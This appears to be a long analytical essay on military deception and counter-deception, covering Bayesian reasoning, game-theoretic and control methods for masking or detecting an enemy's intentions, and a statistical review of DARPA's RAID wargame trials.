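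Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability that starts at zero. Suppose an analyst gives calm a 95 percent chance, a small raid 5 percent, and a mass attack zero. One night he sees signs that he would expect 1 percent of the time during calm, 10 percent before a small raid, and 80 percent before a mass attack.

| | Mass attack starts at 0% | Mass attack starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 66% | 42% |
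| Small raid | 34% | 22% |
| Mass attack | 0% | 36% |

In the first column, the evidence raises the probability of a raid, even though it fits a mass attack much better. The analyst becomes more worried about a raid and may send a small team when he needs a brigade. If he had moved one percentage point of starting probability from calm to a mass attack, the same evidence would have made a mass attack more likely than a raid. A starting probability of 1 in 100,000 for a mass attack would be nearly as bad as zero, because the same evidence would leave it below a tenth of a percent.

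Israeli officers discussed warning signs on the night before the attack, including Hamas fighters switching their phones to Israeli networks, but they did not conclude that a large attack was coming.

Hamas had encouraged the belief that it wanted calm. It stayed out of fighting between Israel and another Gaza group, Islamic Jihad, in August 2022 and May 2023, and showed interest in permits for Gazans to work in Israel. This behavior may explain why Israel misjudged Hamas's intentions.

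Israel largely deceived itself about what Hamas could do. The New York Times reported in late 2023 that Israel had obtained a Hamas plan for a mass attack more than a year earlier, and that officers had dismissed it as too difficult for Hamas to carry out. In July 2023 an Israeli analyst warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan, but a colonel rejected her assessment. This evidence was accurate and Hamas had not planted it, so Hamas's deception does not explain why Israel underestimated the group's abilities.

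At least some Israelis had therefore thought of the hypothesis, although the organisation as a whole acted almost as if nobody had. This differs from the problem of the bridge that nobody had put in the table, because the people who needed to take the idea seriously already had it in writing. The military's inquiries cannot fully explain why this happened, because the military was investigating itself and did not examine the government's decisions.

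### An enemy who reasons further ahead

The design of a program that models Red's reasoning can leave out a hypothesis it needs. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, explain that an agent whose nested beliefs stop at some depth cannot correctly infer the intentions of an opponent who reasons more deeply. It can only model opponents who reason less deeply than it does. To model a deeper one, it would have to model itself, including the reasoning it was using to do so.

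An opponent that reasons more deeply can simulate how its victim will interpret each action, then choose the one that causes the most useful mistake. The victim may update its beliefs perfectly by Bayes' rule and still be misled, because the true explanation is not among those it considers.

*Detecting and Deterring Manipulation in a Cognitive Hierarchy* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a buyer choosing between two items in a shop, which the buyer values at 7 and 3. The seller watches which item the buyer approaches, infers that it is the favourite, and raises its price. A buyer who understands this will approach the item worth 3. The seller then raises the price of that item and lowers the price of the other, so the buyer gets the item worth 7 for less.

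A more sceptical seller would partly ignore the approach, and a buyer who reasoned more deeply still would plan for that scepticism. But a player can be too sceptical. In *Mind Games*, a set of slides on this research, Dayan describes a repeated game in which one player offers to share some money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. A cunning first player may pretend to make offers at random. A partner who knows this trick finds it hard to recognise someone whose offers really are random, and loses money by being too suspicious, which Dayan labels "paranoia". The KGB made a similar mistake when it read NATO's defensive procedures as cover for an attack.

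The result about depth applies to agents that act on their model of the opponent. Blue's 80–20 mix in the two-site example keeps its guarantee no matter how deeply Red reasons, which is one of the best arguments for the game-theoretic approach. Red also has to judge correctly how deeply Blue reasons, since a Blue that reasons simply may miss an elaborate bluff.

### Reflexive control

The Soviet mathematical psychologist Vladimir Lefebvre began developing a theory of such manipulation in the 1960s. He called it reflexive control, and Soviet military writers later took it up. One side gives its enemy premises that will lead him to decide to do what that side wants. The enemy thinks he is choosing freely, and in a sense he is, because he reaches the decision by his own reasoning.

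The premises can be about the situation, the enemy's goals, his methods or the time he has left to decide. Blue's decoy in the two-site example changes Red's view of the situation, but it works only if Red becomes more than 80 percent sure that the guard is at A.

But suppose Blue also spreads a rumour that raises the value Red places on B from 1 to 4. Both sites are now worth 4 to Red, so Red will attack B whenever it is more than 50 percent sure that the guard is at A. The rumour lets Blue succeed with a weaker decoy, one that leaves Red only 60 percent sure.

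The rumour could also backfire. If B is so valuable, Red may wonder why Blue would leave it unguarded, and its confidence that the guard is at A could fall below 50 percent. Blue would have to know how Red connects the two pieces of information, but it may understand Red's reasoning no better than it knows Red's plans. The Soviet experience with RYAN suggests how difficult this is. The Soviets had a theory of how to control their enemies' decisions, but they could not reliably judge whether those enemies were planning a nuclear attack.

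It is also difficult to show that reflexive control has worked. This requires showing that the enemy received the premise, that it affected his decision, and that he would otherwise have chosen differently. Western analysts have often used the theory to explain Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014, when soldiers without insignia gave other governments a reason to hesitate, but those governments had good reasons of their own to avoid fighting Russia. The theory is hard to test if every convenient mistake by an enemy counts as a success. It is still a useful way to plan a deception, but there is little evidence that it works better than ordinary deception.

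### Hidden values

An enemy can also mislead Blue about what it wants, sometimes with very little loss to itself. Suppose Blue guards A 79 percent of the time. Red would gain 4 × 0.21 = 0.84 on average by attacking A, and 0.79 by attacking B. If it attacks B ten times in a row, it gives up only 0.5 in total. Blue may conclude that Red cares mainly about B and move the guard there. A single attack on A then brings Red 4, which is 3.16 more than it could expect before. If Blue had kept exactly to the 80–20 mix, Red would have lost nothing on average by attacking B, but it would still have gained from the deception only if Blue then acted on what it thought it had learned.

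Krishnamurthy proposed a test for estimating an enemy radar's objective, and later helped design a way to defeat the test. The test yields a set of possible objectives, which must include the true one if the radar always does its best. In *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022), the radar chooses slightly worse responses that push its true objective towards the edge of the set, where it fits the evidence poorly. An observer looking for the best explanation would then probably choose a different objective.

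The method measures how far the true objective is from failing the test. The radar decides how much to reduce that margin, then calculates the responses that do so with the least loss of performance. In simulations with 50 probing signals, the radar largely hid its objective with only a small loss. The loss depended on the objective being hidden, and one objective needed changes about a tenth as large as another.

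When measurements are noisy, the observer needs a statistical test to decide whether the radar is pursuing any consistent objective at all, and the radar tries to make that test return a false negative. In the extreme case, the radar gives the same response to every probe, which hides its strategy best but also reduces its performance the most.

Deception can hide a system's limits as well as its aims. In *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the same researchers had a radar conceal its budget for signal power by deliberately exceeding it. An enemy who misjudged that budget might also misjudge how much jamming the radar could overcome.

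Both methods assume that the observer does not know about the masking, and the radar needs information about how the observer draws its conclusions. *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (2024) proposes a method that avoids the second requirement, because it does not depend on which learning method the observer uses. The agent calculates a false set of rewards whose best behaviour differs as much as possible from the agent's own best behaviour. It then uses these false rewards to avoid actions that would reveal its real ones.

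*Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* distinguishes between making an observer infer any wrong goal, making it infer a particular wrong goal, and making a false goal look as likely as the true one. In simulations of network defence, the deceivers achieved all three while keeping at least 98 percent of the reward they could have earned without deception. That figure comes from one kind of problem, and a commander whose only good road leads straight to his target would have to sacrifice much more of the reward to deceive an observer.

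### When more data helps

More data can make a deception more effective if the deceiver supplies it. An analyst who assumes that agents are honest will find ten enemy-controlled agents more persuasive than three, and the next build-up will look safer after twenty harmless exercises than after ten. If the analyst gives the true explanation a probability of zero, more evidence only shifts belief among the wrong ones. Reports from a source the enemy does not control can correct planted evidence, but they cannot supply a missing explanation unless someone treats them as a reason to expand the list of possibilities.

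It is less clear whether probing an enemy more often will reveal his hidden values. Pattanayak and colleagues proved an upper limit on the chance that a radar fails to hide its budget when its information about the probes is noisy. This limit does not settle the question. It appears to shrink with each additional probe, which would favour the radar, but it also depends on quantities that can grow with the number of probes. Observing the enemy in different situations is more promising than repeating the same one, because faking an action may harm him little in one situation and a lot in another.

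Data helps most when the observer learns the truth after each attempt, as in the experiments by Cao and colleagues. Even deceivers that changed their routes in response to the observer's last guess fell behind, because the observer had improved by then.

The deceiver that kept fooling the observer anticipated what the observer would learn, but it also had the great advantage of seeing the observer's guess after every journey. The Allies had a similar advantage in 1944, because they could read many German messages and check whether Fortitude was working. The Germans had much worse feedback, since they could find out that Normandy was the main landing only by waiting for a second landing, which did not happen.

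## How can deception be detected, or its damage limited?

German commanders in 1944 could have protected themselves against deception in two ways without waiting for a second landing. They could have tried to find out whether the army group in south-east England was real, or they could have placed their reserves so that a wrong guess about Calais did less harm. Detection means working out whether the evidence is true. A commander who limits the damage accepts that he may never know and looks for a plan that works tolerably well either way.

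Blue's 80–20 mix in the two-site example ignores evidence, so deception cannot harm Blue, but Blue also gains nothing from accurate evidence. Control theorists and game theorists have looked for plans that use evidence without depending on it entirely.

### Acting on a doubtful picture

*Robustness Against Deception in Unmanned Vehicle Decision Making* (McEneaney and Singh, 2007) compared three ways of handling deception in one small game. Red has four ground vehicles, such as tanks, and tries to get at least one down either of two routes to a valuable Blue site. Blue has two armed drones, which Red cannot shoot down, but a drone needs at least two turns to switch routes. Red can hide vehicles on one route and run decoys on the other. At the end, Blue loses 1 point for each surviving Red vehicle and 20 if it has lost the site.

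In the naive approach, Blue works out the most likely arrangement of Red's vehicles and treats it as certain. If decoys make an attack on the right look 51 percent likely, Blue plans as if that attack were sure to come.

The risk-sensitive approach also considers how much each arrangement would cost Blue. Blue adds the logarithm of the arrangement's probability to κ (kappa) times its cost, and prepares for the arrangement with the highest total. This produces the same ranking as a simpler formula:

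Weight = probability × exp(κ × cost)

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that Red's main force is in the north, where a surprise would cost Blue 3, and an 80 percent chance that it is in the south, where a surprise would cost 1. With κ at 1:

North: 0.2 × exp(3) = 4.0

South: 0.8 × exp(1) = 2.2

Blue therefore prepares for the north, although it is 80 percent sure that Red is in the south. If its probabilities are right, this is a mistake, because the expected loss is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 if it prepares for the north and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 if it prepares for the south. The extra caution helps only if Red has distorted the evidence and the true chance of a northern attack is above 25 percent.

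The price rises quickly with κ:

| κ | Blue prepares for the north if its probability is above |
|---|---|
| 0 (naive) | 50% |
| 0.55 | 25% |
| 1 | 12% |
| 2 | 2% |

With κ at 2, even a 2 percent chance of a northern attack would make Blue prepare for it, raising its average loss from 0.06 to 0.98. The right value of κ depends on the scale of the payoffs, as λ does in the quantal response model, so no single value suits every problem.

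In the drone game, McEneaney and Singh tried values of κ from 0 to 10 and simulated 8,000 games for each. Blue did best with κ between 0.5 and 0.6. When κ was large, Blue did worse than with the naive approach, because it ignored its observations and always planned for the worst case.

The deception-robust approach did better than the risk-sensitive one at any setting. The costs appear only on a graph with a scale from 5 to 20, so the ranking is clearer than the exact differences.

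An ordinary Bayesian estimate needs an assumption about how Red behaves, such as how often it uses decoys. The deception-robust approach doesn't. For every sequence of Red actions that could have led to what Blue saw, it works out what Blue would believe if Blue knew Red had acted that way, and it tracks what the sequence would have cost. Blue then chooses the action with the least bad worst case across all those beliefs. This lets Blue allow for the tanks on the right being decoys without estimating how likely that is.

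This takes a lot of computing, because the number of sequences can multiply every turn. If Red had nine combinations of hiding and decoys to choose from, there could be about 3.5 billion sequences after ten turns. McEneaney and Singh wrote that discarding some of the possibilities was critical, and that larger problems might force Blue to use the risk-sensitive approach instead. Their proof relies on an assumption they admitted is difficult to verify for a given problem. Like the other methods, this one gives no protection against a trick that nobody put in the model.

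*Deception Robust Control for automated cyber defense resource allocation* (Ariyur, Lawson and colleagues, 2011) proposed using the same approach to manage a computer network's sensors and defences.

### When the enemy's type shifts

Risk-sensitive planning can also lead Blue to plan for disasters it can do nothing about. McEneaney and Singh's version scores an arrangement by what Blue should expect to lose even if it plays well from then on. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that Red's whole army is coming from the west, and that Blue would lose 10 whatever it did. With κ at 1, that possibility gets a weight of 0.01 × exp(10), or about 220, and Blue plans for that attack.

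Blue avoids this by planning to minimise regret, which is the difference between its result and the best it could have achieved if it had known the truth. An attack from the west causes no regret, because knowing about it would not have helped.

*Beyond Bayesian Nash* (Aggarwal and How, 2026) uses regret to protect Blue from an enemy whose type is hidden and whose habits may change. In Harsanyi's games, each type of enemy has a fixed probability. In the paper's example, Red can hide a flag in three places. Blue expects Red to use them 60, 10 and 30 percent of the time, but Red could change these probabilities to 0, 5 and 95 percent. An equilibrium calculated from the old figures might then do very badly.

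Aggarwal and How's method looks for the plan with the smallest worst-case average regret across a range of changes to the probabilities Blue assigns to each type. Types that Blue considers rare must remain fairly rare, but otherwise the probabilities can change freely. In a worked example with three types, the third type's probability started at 5 percent and could not exceed 15 percent. They compared their method with one that maximises Blue's worst average payoff over the same range.

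| | Minimising regret | Maximising the worst payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Average payoff across the range | 0.735 | 0.696 |
| Worst payoff in the range | 0.435 | 0.627 |

A commander might prefer to minimise regret if a bad outcome would be survivable, but should not if it would lose the war. Red had only one possible action in this example, so it illustrates the choice but doesn't test either method against an enemy. Aggarwal and How also report that their method had a much better worst case than the ordinary equilibrium in a capture-the-flag game between teams.

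Assuming that rare types stay rare is reasonable if something physical makes them rare, such as terrain that few vehicles can cross, but dangerous if Blue only believes they are rare. Israeli intelligence considered a mass attack by Hamas very unlikely, and Hamas had a strong reason to choose the attack that Israel was least prepared for.

### Hiding something in return

Blue can also limit the damage from Red's deception by hiding information itself. *Deception and Counter Deception in Adversarial Graph Traversal Game* (Rostobaya, Berneburg and Shishika, 2026) studies a game in which Blue travels across a road network to one of two destinations while Red makes some roads harder to travel. Blue can hide its destination, and Red can hide which roads it can damage.

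| Who has a secret | Blue's expected cost |
|---|---|
| Neither | 18.76 |
| Only Red | 20.30 |
| Only Blue | 14.70 |
| Both | 18.41 |

Hiding its destination saves Blue 4.06 if Red has no secret, but only 1.89 if Red has one too. The saving is smaller because Blue must also choose a route that is safe against whatever Red may be able to do, so it cannot concentrate on misleading Red. Blue still gains more from its own secret than it loses from Red's.

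Each side gives something up to keep its secret. When only Blue has a secret, it sometimes starts out on the best route to the wrong destination and turns off where the routes divide. When only Red has a secret, a Red that could do more immediate damage holds back and makes the same first move as the other type. Blue learns nothing from that move, so it still thinks there is an 80 percent chance that it faces the more common type. Red does not need to leave Blue as uncertain as possible here, at 50–50, as some earlier research suggested a deceiver should.

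*Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (2026) has a similar result for a defender protecting a real asset and a decoy. One type of defender sends its forces to the decoy 29 percent of the time, which leaves the attacker with no preference between the two targets when it has to choose. A defender that aimed only to confuse the attacker could do worse. If real enemies behave like this, Blue should look hardest for deception where a false belief would change Blue's decision.

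### Comparing hypotheses

A well-known method for detecting deception is analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA because intelligence analysts tend to pick a favourite explanation and collect evidence for it. The analyst lists every reasonable hypothesis and checks each piece of evidence against all of them. The aim is to reject hypotheses rather than confirm them, so the analyst favours the one with the least evidence against it.

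| Evidence | Red will attack in the north | The north is a feint |
|---|---|---|
| Columns driving north | Fits | Fits |
| Heavy radio traffic in the north | Fits | Fits |
| No field hospital in the north | Does not fit | Fits |
| Bridging equipment in the south | Does not fit | Fits |

An analyst who considered only a northern attack might find the columns and the radio traffic convincing. With the table, he can see that neither helps him choose between the hypotheses, and he can focus on the hospital and the bridges.

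A weakness of Heuer's method is that a hypothesis of deception can fit almost anything. If Red did build a hospital in the north, a suspicious analyst could call it part of the feint. Counting the evidence that does not fit would therefore favour deception even when there is none. The analyst can correct for this with Bayes' rule by estimating how likely each piece of evidence is under each hypothesis. A hospital is less likely if the northern activity is a feint, because few feints include one. Frank Stech and Christopher Elsaesser combined Heuer's method with Bayesian networks and applied it to the Battle of Midway, although they knew how the battle had ended.

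Experiments give the method little support. In 2008 Paul Lehner and colleagues asked people to analyse the 1989 explosion aboard the battleship USS Iowa. The method reduced their bias towards evidence that confirmed their existing beliefs, but only among those with no professional experience of analysis. David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami tested 50 intelligence analysts in 2018, some of whom had just learned the method. Those who used it better judged which information was useful, but their probability estimates were slightly less accurate than the others'. Adjusting the estimates to add up to 100 percent, and then averaging them across analysts, reduced the error by 61 percent.

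No one tried to deceive the analysts in either experiment, so the method might still be useful against deception. Its most plausible benefit is making a staff write down a feint as one of the hypotheses, since Bayes' rule does not generate hypotheses.

### Looking for what does not fit

Barton Whaley, a historian of deception, argued that every deception leaves clues, because the deceiver has to hide something real and show something false, and can do neither perfectly. These clues are incongruities, or differences between what the victim sees and what he should see if the deceiver's story were true.

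Israel had such a clue in 1973. A day or two before the attack, the Soviet Union began flying the families of its advisers out of Egypt and Syria, which made little sense if Egypt was only holding an exercise. After 20 harmless build-ups, the formula used earlier puts the chance of war at less than 5 percent. If an evacuation was 20 times as likely before a war as before an exercise (an invented figure), seeing one would have raised that chance to about 49 percent. Israeli intelligence knew about the evacuation but still thought war unlikely.

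To detect deception, people must interpret incongruities as well as notice them. In 2001 Paul Johnson, Stefano Grazioli and two colleagues gave 24 partners at accounting firms the accounts of four real companies that had committed fraud. Many of the partners missed the manipulation, but a few consistently detected it. Johnson and his colleagues concluded that these few had interpreted the inconsistencies by asking what the managers wanted and what they could have done to get it.

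Software can test for incongruities statistically. In a sequential test, it calculates after each observation how many times more likely the evidence so far is if the enemy is deceiving than if he is not. It raises the alarm when this ratio reaches a chosen limit, such as 20. The alarm comes after five observations if each is twice as likely under deception, but if each is only 1.1 times as likely, it takes 32, and the battle may be over by then.

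A deceiver who knows about the test can therefore keep each clue small. *Adversarial Decision-Making in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a contest in which one side tests the other's aims in this way, while the other disturbs its own behaviour to distort the result. In *Deception in Linear-Quadratic Control*, Kim, Zhou and colleagues (2026) designed changes to an agent's path that would corrupt an observer's conclusions without setting off a sequential test. Keeping the clues small also limits how far the deceiver can stray from normal behaviour, so even a test he can evade may reduce the damage.

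### Noticing a deception without understanding it

Alon and colleagues built their ℵ-IPOMDP method (ℵ is the Hebrew letter aleph) for a victim who cannot reason deeply enough to understand a deception. The victim can still notice that its opponent is not behaving like any opponent it knows.

They tested the method in 12 rounds of the money-sharing game described earlier. In each round, the sender offers the receiver a share of one unit, and neither gets anything if the receiver refuses. The receiver knows that some senders make random offers and that others are selfish but will raise a low offer if it is refused. A deceiver opens with a generous offer, so the receiver concludes that the sender is random and that refusing is pointless. The deceiver then makes very low offers. Bayes' rule does not expose the trick, because a random sender is equally likely to make any offer.

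The ℵ-IPOMDP method adds two checks. One uses the file-compression program gzip to compare the sequence of offers with 200 simulated sequences for each known type of sender. Repetitive data compresses well, so a long run of identical low offers shrinks too much to look random. The other check compares the receiver's total earnings with the earnings expected from each type. If no known type passes both checks, the receiver stops relying on its model and refuses every further offer. This punishes both players, but a deceiver who can foresee it has a reason to behave better.

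With one pair of settings, the method reduced the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40 percent. The deceivers could simulate the checks, so they kept posing as random senders but made more varied and more generous offers to avoid triggering a check.

The results were worse against a greedier deceiver, who insisted on keeping at least half of the money. The checks usually ended the game early, and in all but one of 25 combinations of settings the receiver earned less than the 0.1 per round it would have received by tolerating the deception. The sender also lost heavily. The threat of ending cooperation might help to preserve a ceasefire, where both sides would lose by it, but an enemy already fighting an all-out war has little cooperation to lose.

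In a zero-sum game, the method has the victim switch to minimax. Alon and colleagues tested this on a player whose opponent had seen through its bluff and was winning 2 points a round. The player noticed that the opponent's moves didn't match the behavior it expected, and switched. From then on, neither side gained anything.

Blue could use the same idea in the two-site example. Suppose Red has been attacking each site half the time, so Blue always guards A, which saves it 0.3 per attack compared with the 80–20 mix. Blue plans to return to the mix if Red attacks B five times in a row. If Red has switched to B for good, Blue loses an extra 1 in total over those five attacks, about as much as it saves in three or four ordinary attacks. If Red has not changed, such a run will still happen by chance about once in every 62 attacks.

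If Blue always guards B because Red has attacked A only one time in ten, an alarm is much less useful. Blue expects an occasional attack on A, so it might wait for two in a row before becoming suspicious. It would lose 6.4 more in those two attacks than with the 80–20 mix, as much as it would save in 16 ordinary attacks. Blue can safely rely on an alarm only if it can survive the attacks that trigger it.

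### Why most alarms are false

The ℵ-IPOMDP receiver often penalized senders who were not deceiving it. When the sender really was random, the receiver's checks wrongly ended the game nearly every time at the strictest settings and in somewhat less than half of games at the loosest. Even with loose settings, the receiver earned an average of about 0.4 per round with random senders, instead of the expected 0.5.

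A much better detector would still produce mostly false alarms if deception were rare. Suppose that a program detects 90 percent of deceptions and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest moves. If 1 in 100 of Red's moves is deceptive, then 1,000 moves will include 10 deceptions, of which the program catches 9. It will also flag about 50 of the 990 honest moves. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an alarm is right is:

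(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05), or about 15 percent.

| Share of moves that are deceptive | Alarms per 1,000 moves | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 135 | 67% |
| 1 in 100 | 59 | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51 | 2% |

Catching every deception instead of 90 percent would raise the share of alarms that are real from 15 percent to only 17. Halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 27 percent. Adding a second test with the same error rates, and acting only when both raise the alarm, would raise it to 77 percent if the tests' errors were independent. Two programs monitoring the same radio traffic would probably make many of the same mistakes. A count of deceptions caught, such as the feints that RAID detected in its trials, therefore means little without a count of false alarms.

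Red also influences how rare deception is. Hespanha, Ateşkan and Kızılocak found in *Deception in Non-Cooperative Games with Partial Information* that deception becomes useless against an intelligent opponent when the deceiver can manipulate too much of what the opponent sees. Lying too often probably has the same effect, since Blue will learn to ignore what it sees. If Red saves its lies for important occasions, it is more believable and Blue's alarms are less reliable.

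An alarm that is right 15 percent of the time can still be worth acting on. In the earlier example of the build-ups, Blue should mobilise whenever the chance of attack is above 1 in 15. If each deception concealed an attack, Blue should mobilise at every alarm, even though about six in seven alarms would be false. Its commanders would have to keep responding after a long run of false alarms, and Red could lengthen that run by setting off the alarm on purpose. A smaller response, such as sending a drone to look at the southern bridges, would be easier to keep up.

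## Did DARPA's RAID system predict the enemy better than officers did?

RAID combined several of these methods in one program, and DARPA tested it against people. DARPA's call for proposals, *Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making (RAID)* (2004), divided the work into four jobs: predicting Red's actions, detecting Red's deceptions, joining the two programs, and running the experiments. The company that ran the experiments had to be independent of the developers. DARPA warned that the results would largely decide whether funding continued.

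### The two modules

RAID's Adversarial Reasoning Module predicted what Red would do. One half of it estimated each team's mood and goals, using a belief network and the BEE software. The other half used Linguistic Geometry to work out moves and countermoves. A second module, for deception reasoning, looked for feints, decoys and hidden teams, partly by using risk-sensitive estimation.

The modules shared their results. For example, if the deception module calculated that three unseen teams were probably in a market, the other module would include them when it predicted Red's moves. Predicting Red also required assumptions about Blue, so RAID produced recommendations for Blue as a by-product. The commander saw Red's predicted moves as red lines on a map and RAID's recommended moves for Blue as blue lines.

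In the 2005 trials, RAID took two minutes on average to predict the next 30 minutes of the battle. But its input had to be machine-readable, so someone had to enter a soldier's radio report as data before RAID could use it.

### How the trials worked

Each trial consisted of pairs of games with the same mission, the same starting positions and the same Blue commander. In one game the commander had RAID, and in the other he had four experienced assistants, two for intelligence and two for operations. The two games were several days apart, and the organisers varied which came first, to limit the effect of learning.

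Five experienced wargamers played Red and could use any tactics. The organisers did not tell them whether they were facing RAID or the staff, and the players said afterwards that they could not tell. This was a harder test than CADET's because Red could fight back.

A game lasted about two hours, with a pause every 15 minutes for new predictions. Blue's score depended on its progress, its losses, how many Red fighters it killed and the harm to civilians. Ownby and Kott report that the organisers discarded a few pairs because something had contaminated the comparison. With so few pairs, discarding any could have shifted the result in either direction.

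### The scores

Kott and Ownby published the scores for all nine valid pairs in the first experiment, held in April 2005.

| Pair | With RAID | With staff | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.91 | 69.76 | +2.15 |
| 2 | 78.34 | 75.07 | +3.27 |
| 3 | 84.66 | 86.81 | −2.15 |
| 4 | 74.22 | 78.11 | −3.89 |
| 5 | 83.04 | 73.35 | +9.69 |
| 6 | 80.25 | 81.41 | −1.16 |
| 7 | 94.83 | 82.93 | +11.90 |
| 8 | 89.31 | 85.92 | +3.39 |
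| 9 | 81.09 | 79.30 | +1.79 |

RAID led in six of the nine pairs, and its average lead across all nine was 2.78 points. Most of that lead came from two pairs, and in the other seven RAID led by an average of only half a point.

A paired t-test compares the average difference with the amount it would be expected to vary by chance. The differences had a standard deviation of 5.21, so:

Standard error = 5.21 / √9 = 1.74

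t = 2.78 / 1.74 = 1.6

If RAID and the staff were equally good, RAID would lead by at least this much about 7.4 percent of the time. Kott and Ownby reported this as a significance of 92.6 percent (100 minus 7.4), below the 95 percent researchers usually require. Their test was also one-sided, so it counted only leads in RAID's favour. Counting equally large leads for the staff would double the 7.4 percent to about 15.

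The second experiment also had nine pairs. Blue averaged 75.5 with RAID and 72.3 with the staff, and Ownby and Kott reported a significance of 81 percent. RAID's lead was slightly larger than in the first experiment, but the results varied about twice as much, so the evidence was weaker.

Over both experiments, RAID led in 11 of 18 pairs. A sign test, which ignores the size of each lead, compares this result with tosses of a fair coin. Eighteen tosses would give 11 or more heads 24 percent of the time.

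Ownby and Kott nevertheless wrote that there was "statistically significant evidence" for RAID. Their full claim was that its predictions were as accurate and effective as those of the staff, and on average more effective. The scores do not establish that RAID was better. They give more support to the claim that it was about as good, although the reported tests were not designed to show that. Pooling the 18 pairs gives RAID an average lead of about 3 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 point behind to 7 points ahead. (This takes the standard deviation of 10 points reported for the second experiment to describe the differences within pairs, which fits the 81 percent.)

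DARPA's target was only for a small staff with RAID to score as high as a larger staff without it. A program that can replace four experienced people in a street battle is useful even if it is no better than they are. DARPA would have needed more than 50 pairs, or over 200 hours of play, to have an 80 percent chance of confirming a real lead of 3 points.

### What RAID did better

The final scores measure prediction only indirectly, because a commander can predict well and still lose. Ownby and Kott also compared the predictions themselves.

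The clearest result was that RAID predicted movement better than the staff did. On average, its error in forecasting Red teams' positions was half the staff's. In some games RAID placed 19 of the 20 teams correctly to within one building. Both RAID's and the staff's forecasts improved as the battle went on and Red's destinations became clearer.

The organisers had told some Red teams to act demoralised or unenthusiastic. RAID and the staff identified mostly the same teams, but RAID did so 10 to 15 minutes sooner, which is a long time in a two-hour battle.

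Red attempted nine feints. RAID caught four and the staff caught three, a difference that Ownby and Kott acknowledged was not statistically significant. They gave no count of false alarms, so RAID's four detections are hard to interpret.

RAID's advantage may have come largely from monitoring the enemy teams more consistently than people do. In interviews afterwards, the staff and the players said that RAID kept track of every team and was not distracted by single events. Four people watching 20 enemy teams will sometimes lose track of one. Software can usefully correct that weakness without any insight into what Red is thinking.

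### What the 2005 trials left out

Blue and Red each knew the position, strength and movement of every team on the other side, which Ownby and Kott compared to chess. This visibility made the problem easier for software that was still immature, but it left much of the deception module unused because there were no hidden teams to find.

The Blue commanders also had to follow RAID's general recommendations, deviating only as needed to carry them out. The scores therefore measured RAID's advice as well as its predictions, and the commanders credited both. Blue could have won a battle because of good advice about timing, even if RAID's forecast of Red was poor.

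The rule may have improved the predictions too. RAID forecast Red's moves by assuming Blue would act in a certain way, and the rule kept Blue close to that assumption. If a commander had ignored the advice and attacked from the other side, Red would have reacted to a move that the forecast did not account for.

Kott and Ownby planned to make later trials harder:

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
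|---|---|---|---|
| Red's force | Up to 20 teams of 3 | Up to 30 teams of 3 to 7 | 200 fighters in changing teams |
| What Blue can see | Everything | What its troops observe | Adds drones and ground sensors |
| Red's deceptions | Feints | Adds hiding and stealthy movement | Adds decoys and diversions by civilians |
| Length of game | 2 hours, with pauses | 2 hours in real time | 4 to 6 hours in real time |

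### When most of Red was hidden

Kott and Milks describe later trials in which Blue started with accurate information on only about 20 to 25 percent of Red's force. During the battle, Blue learned only what its soldiers and sensors could realistically have observed, such as machine-gun fire from a window. RAID and the staff had to estimate where all the Red teams were, including those nobody had seen.

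The researchers scored each estimate by the radius at which circles around all the marked positions contained half of the real Red teams, so a smaller radius was better. They adapted this score from a measure of weapon accuracy because officers already understood that measure. BEE's developers scored their forecasts in much the same way.

The radius was 76 metres or less in 60 percent of RAID's estimates, and 115 metres or less in 60 percent of the staff's. RAID's radius was 50 metres or less in 33.9 percent of its estimates, compared with 9.6 percent of the staff's.

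These are RAID's best results against a hidden enemy, and the gap is large. But they show only how well RAID estimated where Red was at that moment, not how well it predicted what Red would do next.

The measure also leaves out the worse half of each estimate. The table gives invented figures for how far each of four Red teams is from the nearest position marked on each of two maps.

| | Distances in metres | Radius containing half | Radius containing three quarters |
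|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1 | 20, 60, 300, 900 | 60 | 300 |
| Map 2 | 70, 80, 90, 100 | 80 | 90 |

Map 1 gets the better score, although a commander who relied on it could walk into two teams he thought were somewhere else. Kott and Milks admitted that requiring the circles to contain 60 percent of the teams instead of 50 could have led to significantly different conclusions. The measure also doesn't penalize marking too many positions. A map with 40 marks would tend to have smaller circles than one with 20, even if half of the 40 were wrong.

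Timing may explain some of the gap. RAID logged a position for each team every minute, while the staff gave the data collectors a new estimate about every 15 minutes. A team walking at 20 metres a minute covers 300 metres in that time. Unless the scoring allowed for this, some of the staff's error came from their estimates being out of date.

RAID and the staff also made their estimates in different battles. The organisers divided the games at random into two groups that experts considered comparable, rather than using matched pairs as before. What Blue sees depends partly on how it fights, so if RAID's advice led to more contact with Red, RAID would have had more sightings to work with. The test would have been stronger if RAID and a staff had estimated Red's positions in the same battle without seeing each other's answers.

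In the magazine article *DARPA's Raiding the (Enemy's) Mind* (2008), Kott summarized nearly two dozen wargames more modestly, writing that RAID's predictions were comparable to the staff's and occasionally significantly more accurate. The predictions covered between ten minutes and two hours ahead, well short of the five-hour goal for the last phase.

### Are officers the right standard?

Kott and Milks argued that a program like RAID should be judged against human experts instead of against a fixed limit on its error. Their two standards can be written as:

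Fixed limit: P(program's error < acceptable error) > required probability

Human experts: P(program's error < experts' error) > required probability

They objected to the fixed limit because the result depends on the skill of the deceiver and of Blue's scouts. Suppose the limit is an error of 100 metres. Against a clumsy Red, the program is wrong by 60 metres and the staff by 80. Against a skilful Red, the program is wrong by 160 metres and the staff by 180. The same program passes the first test and fails the second, even though it is 20 metres more accurate than the staff in both.

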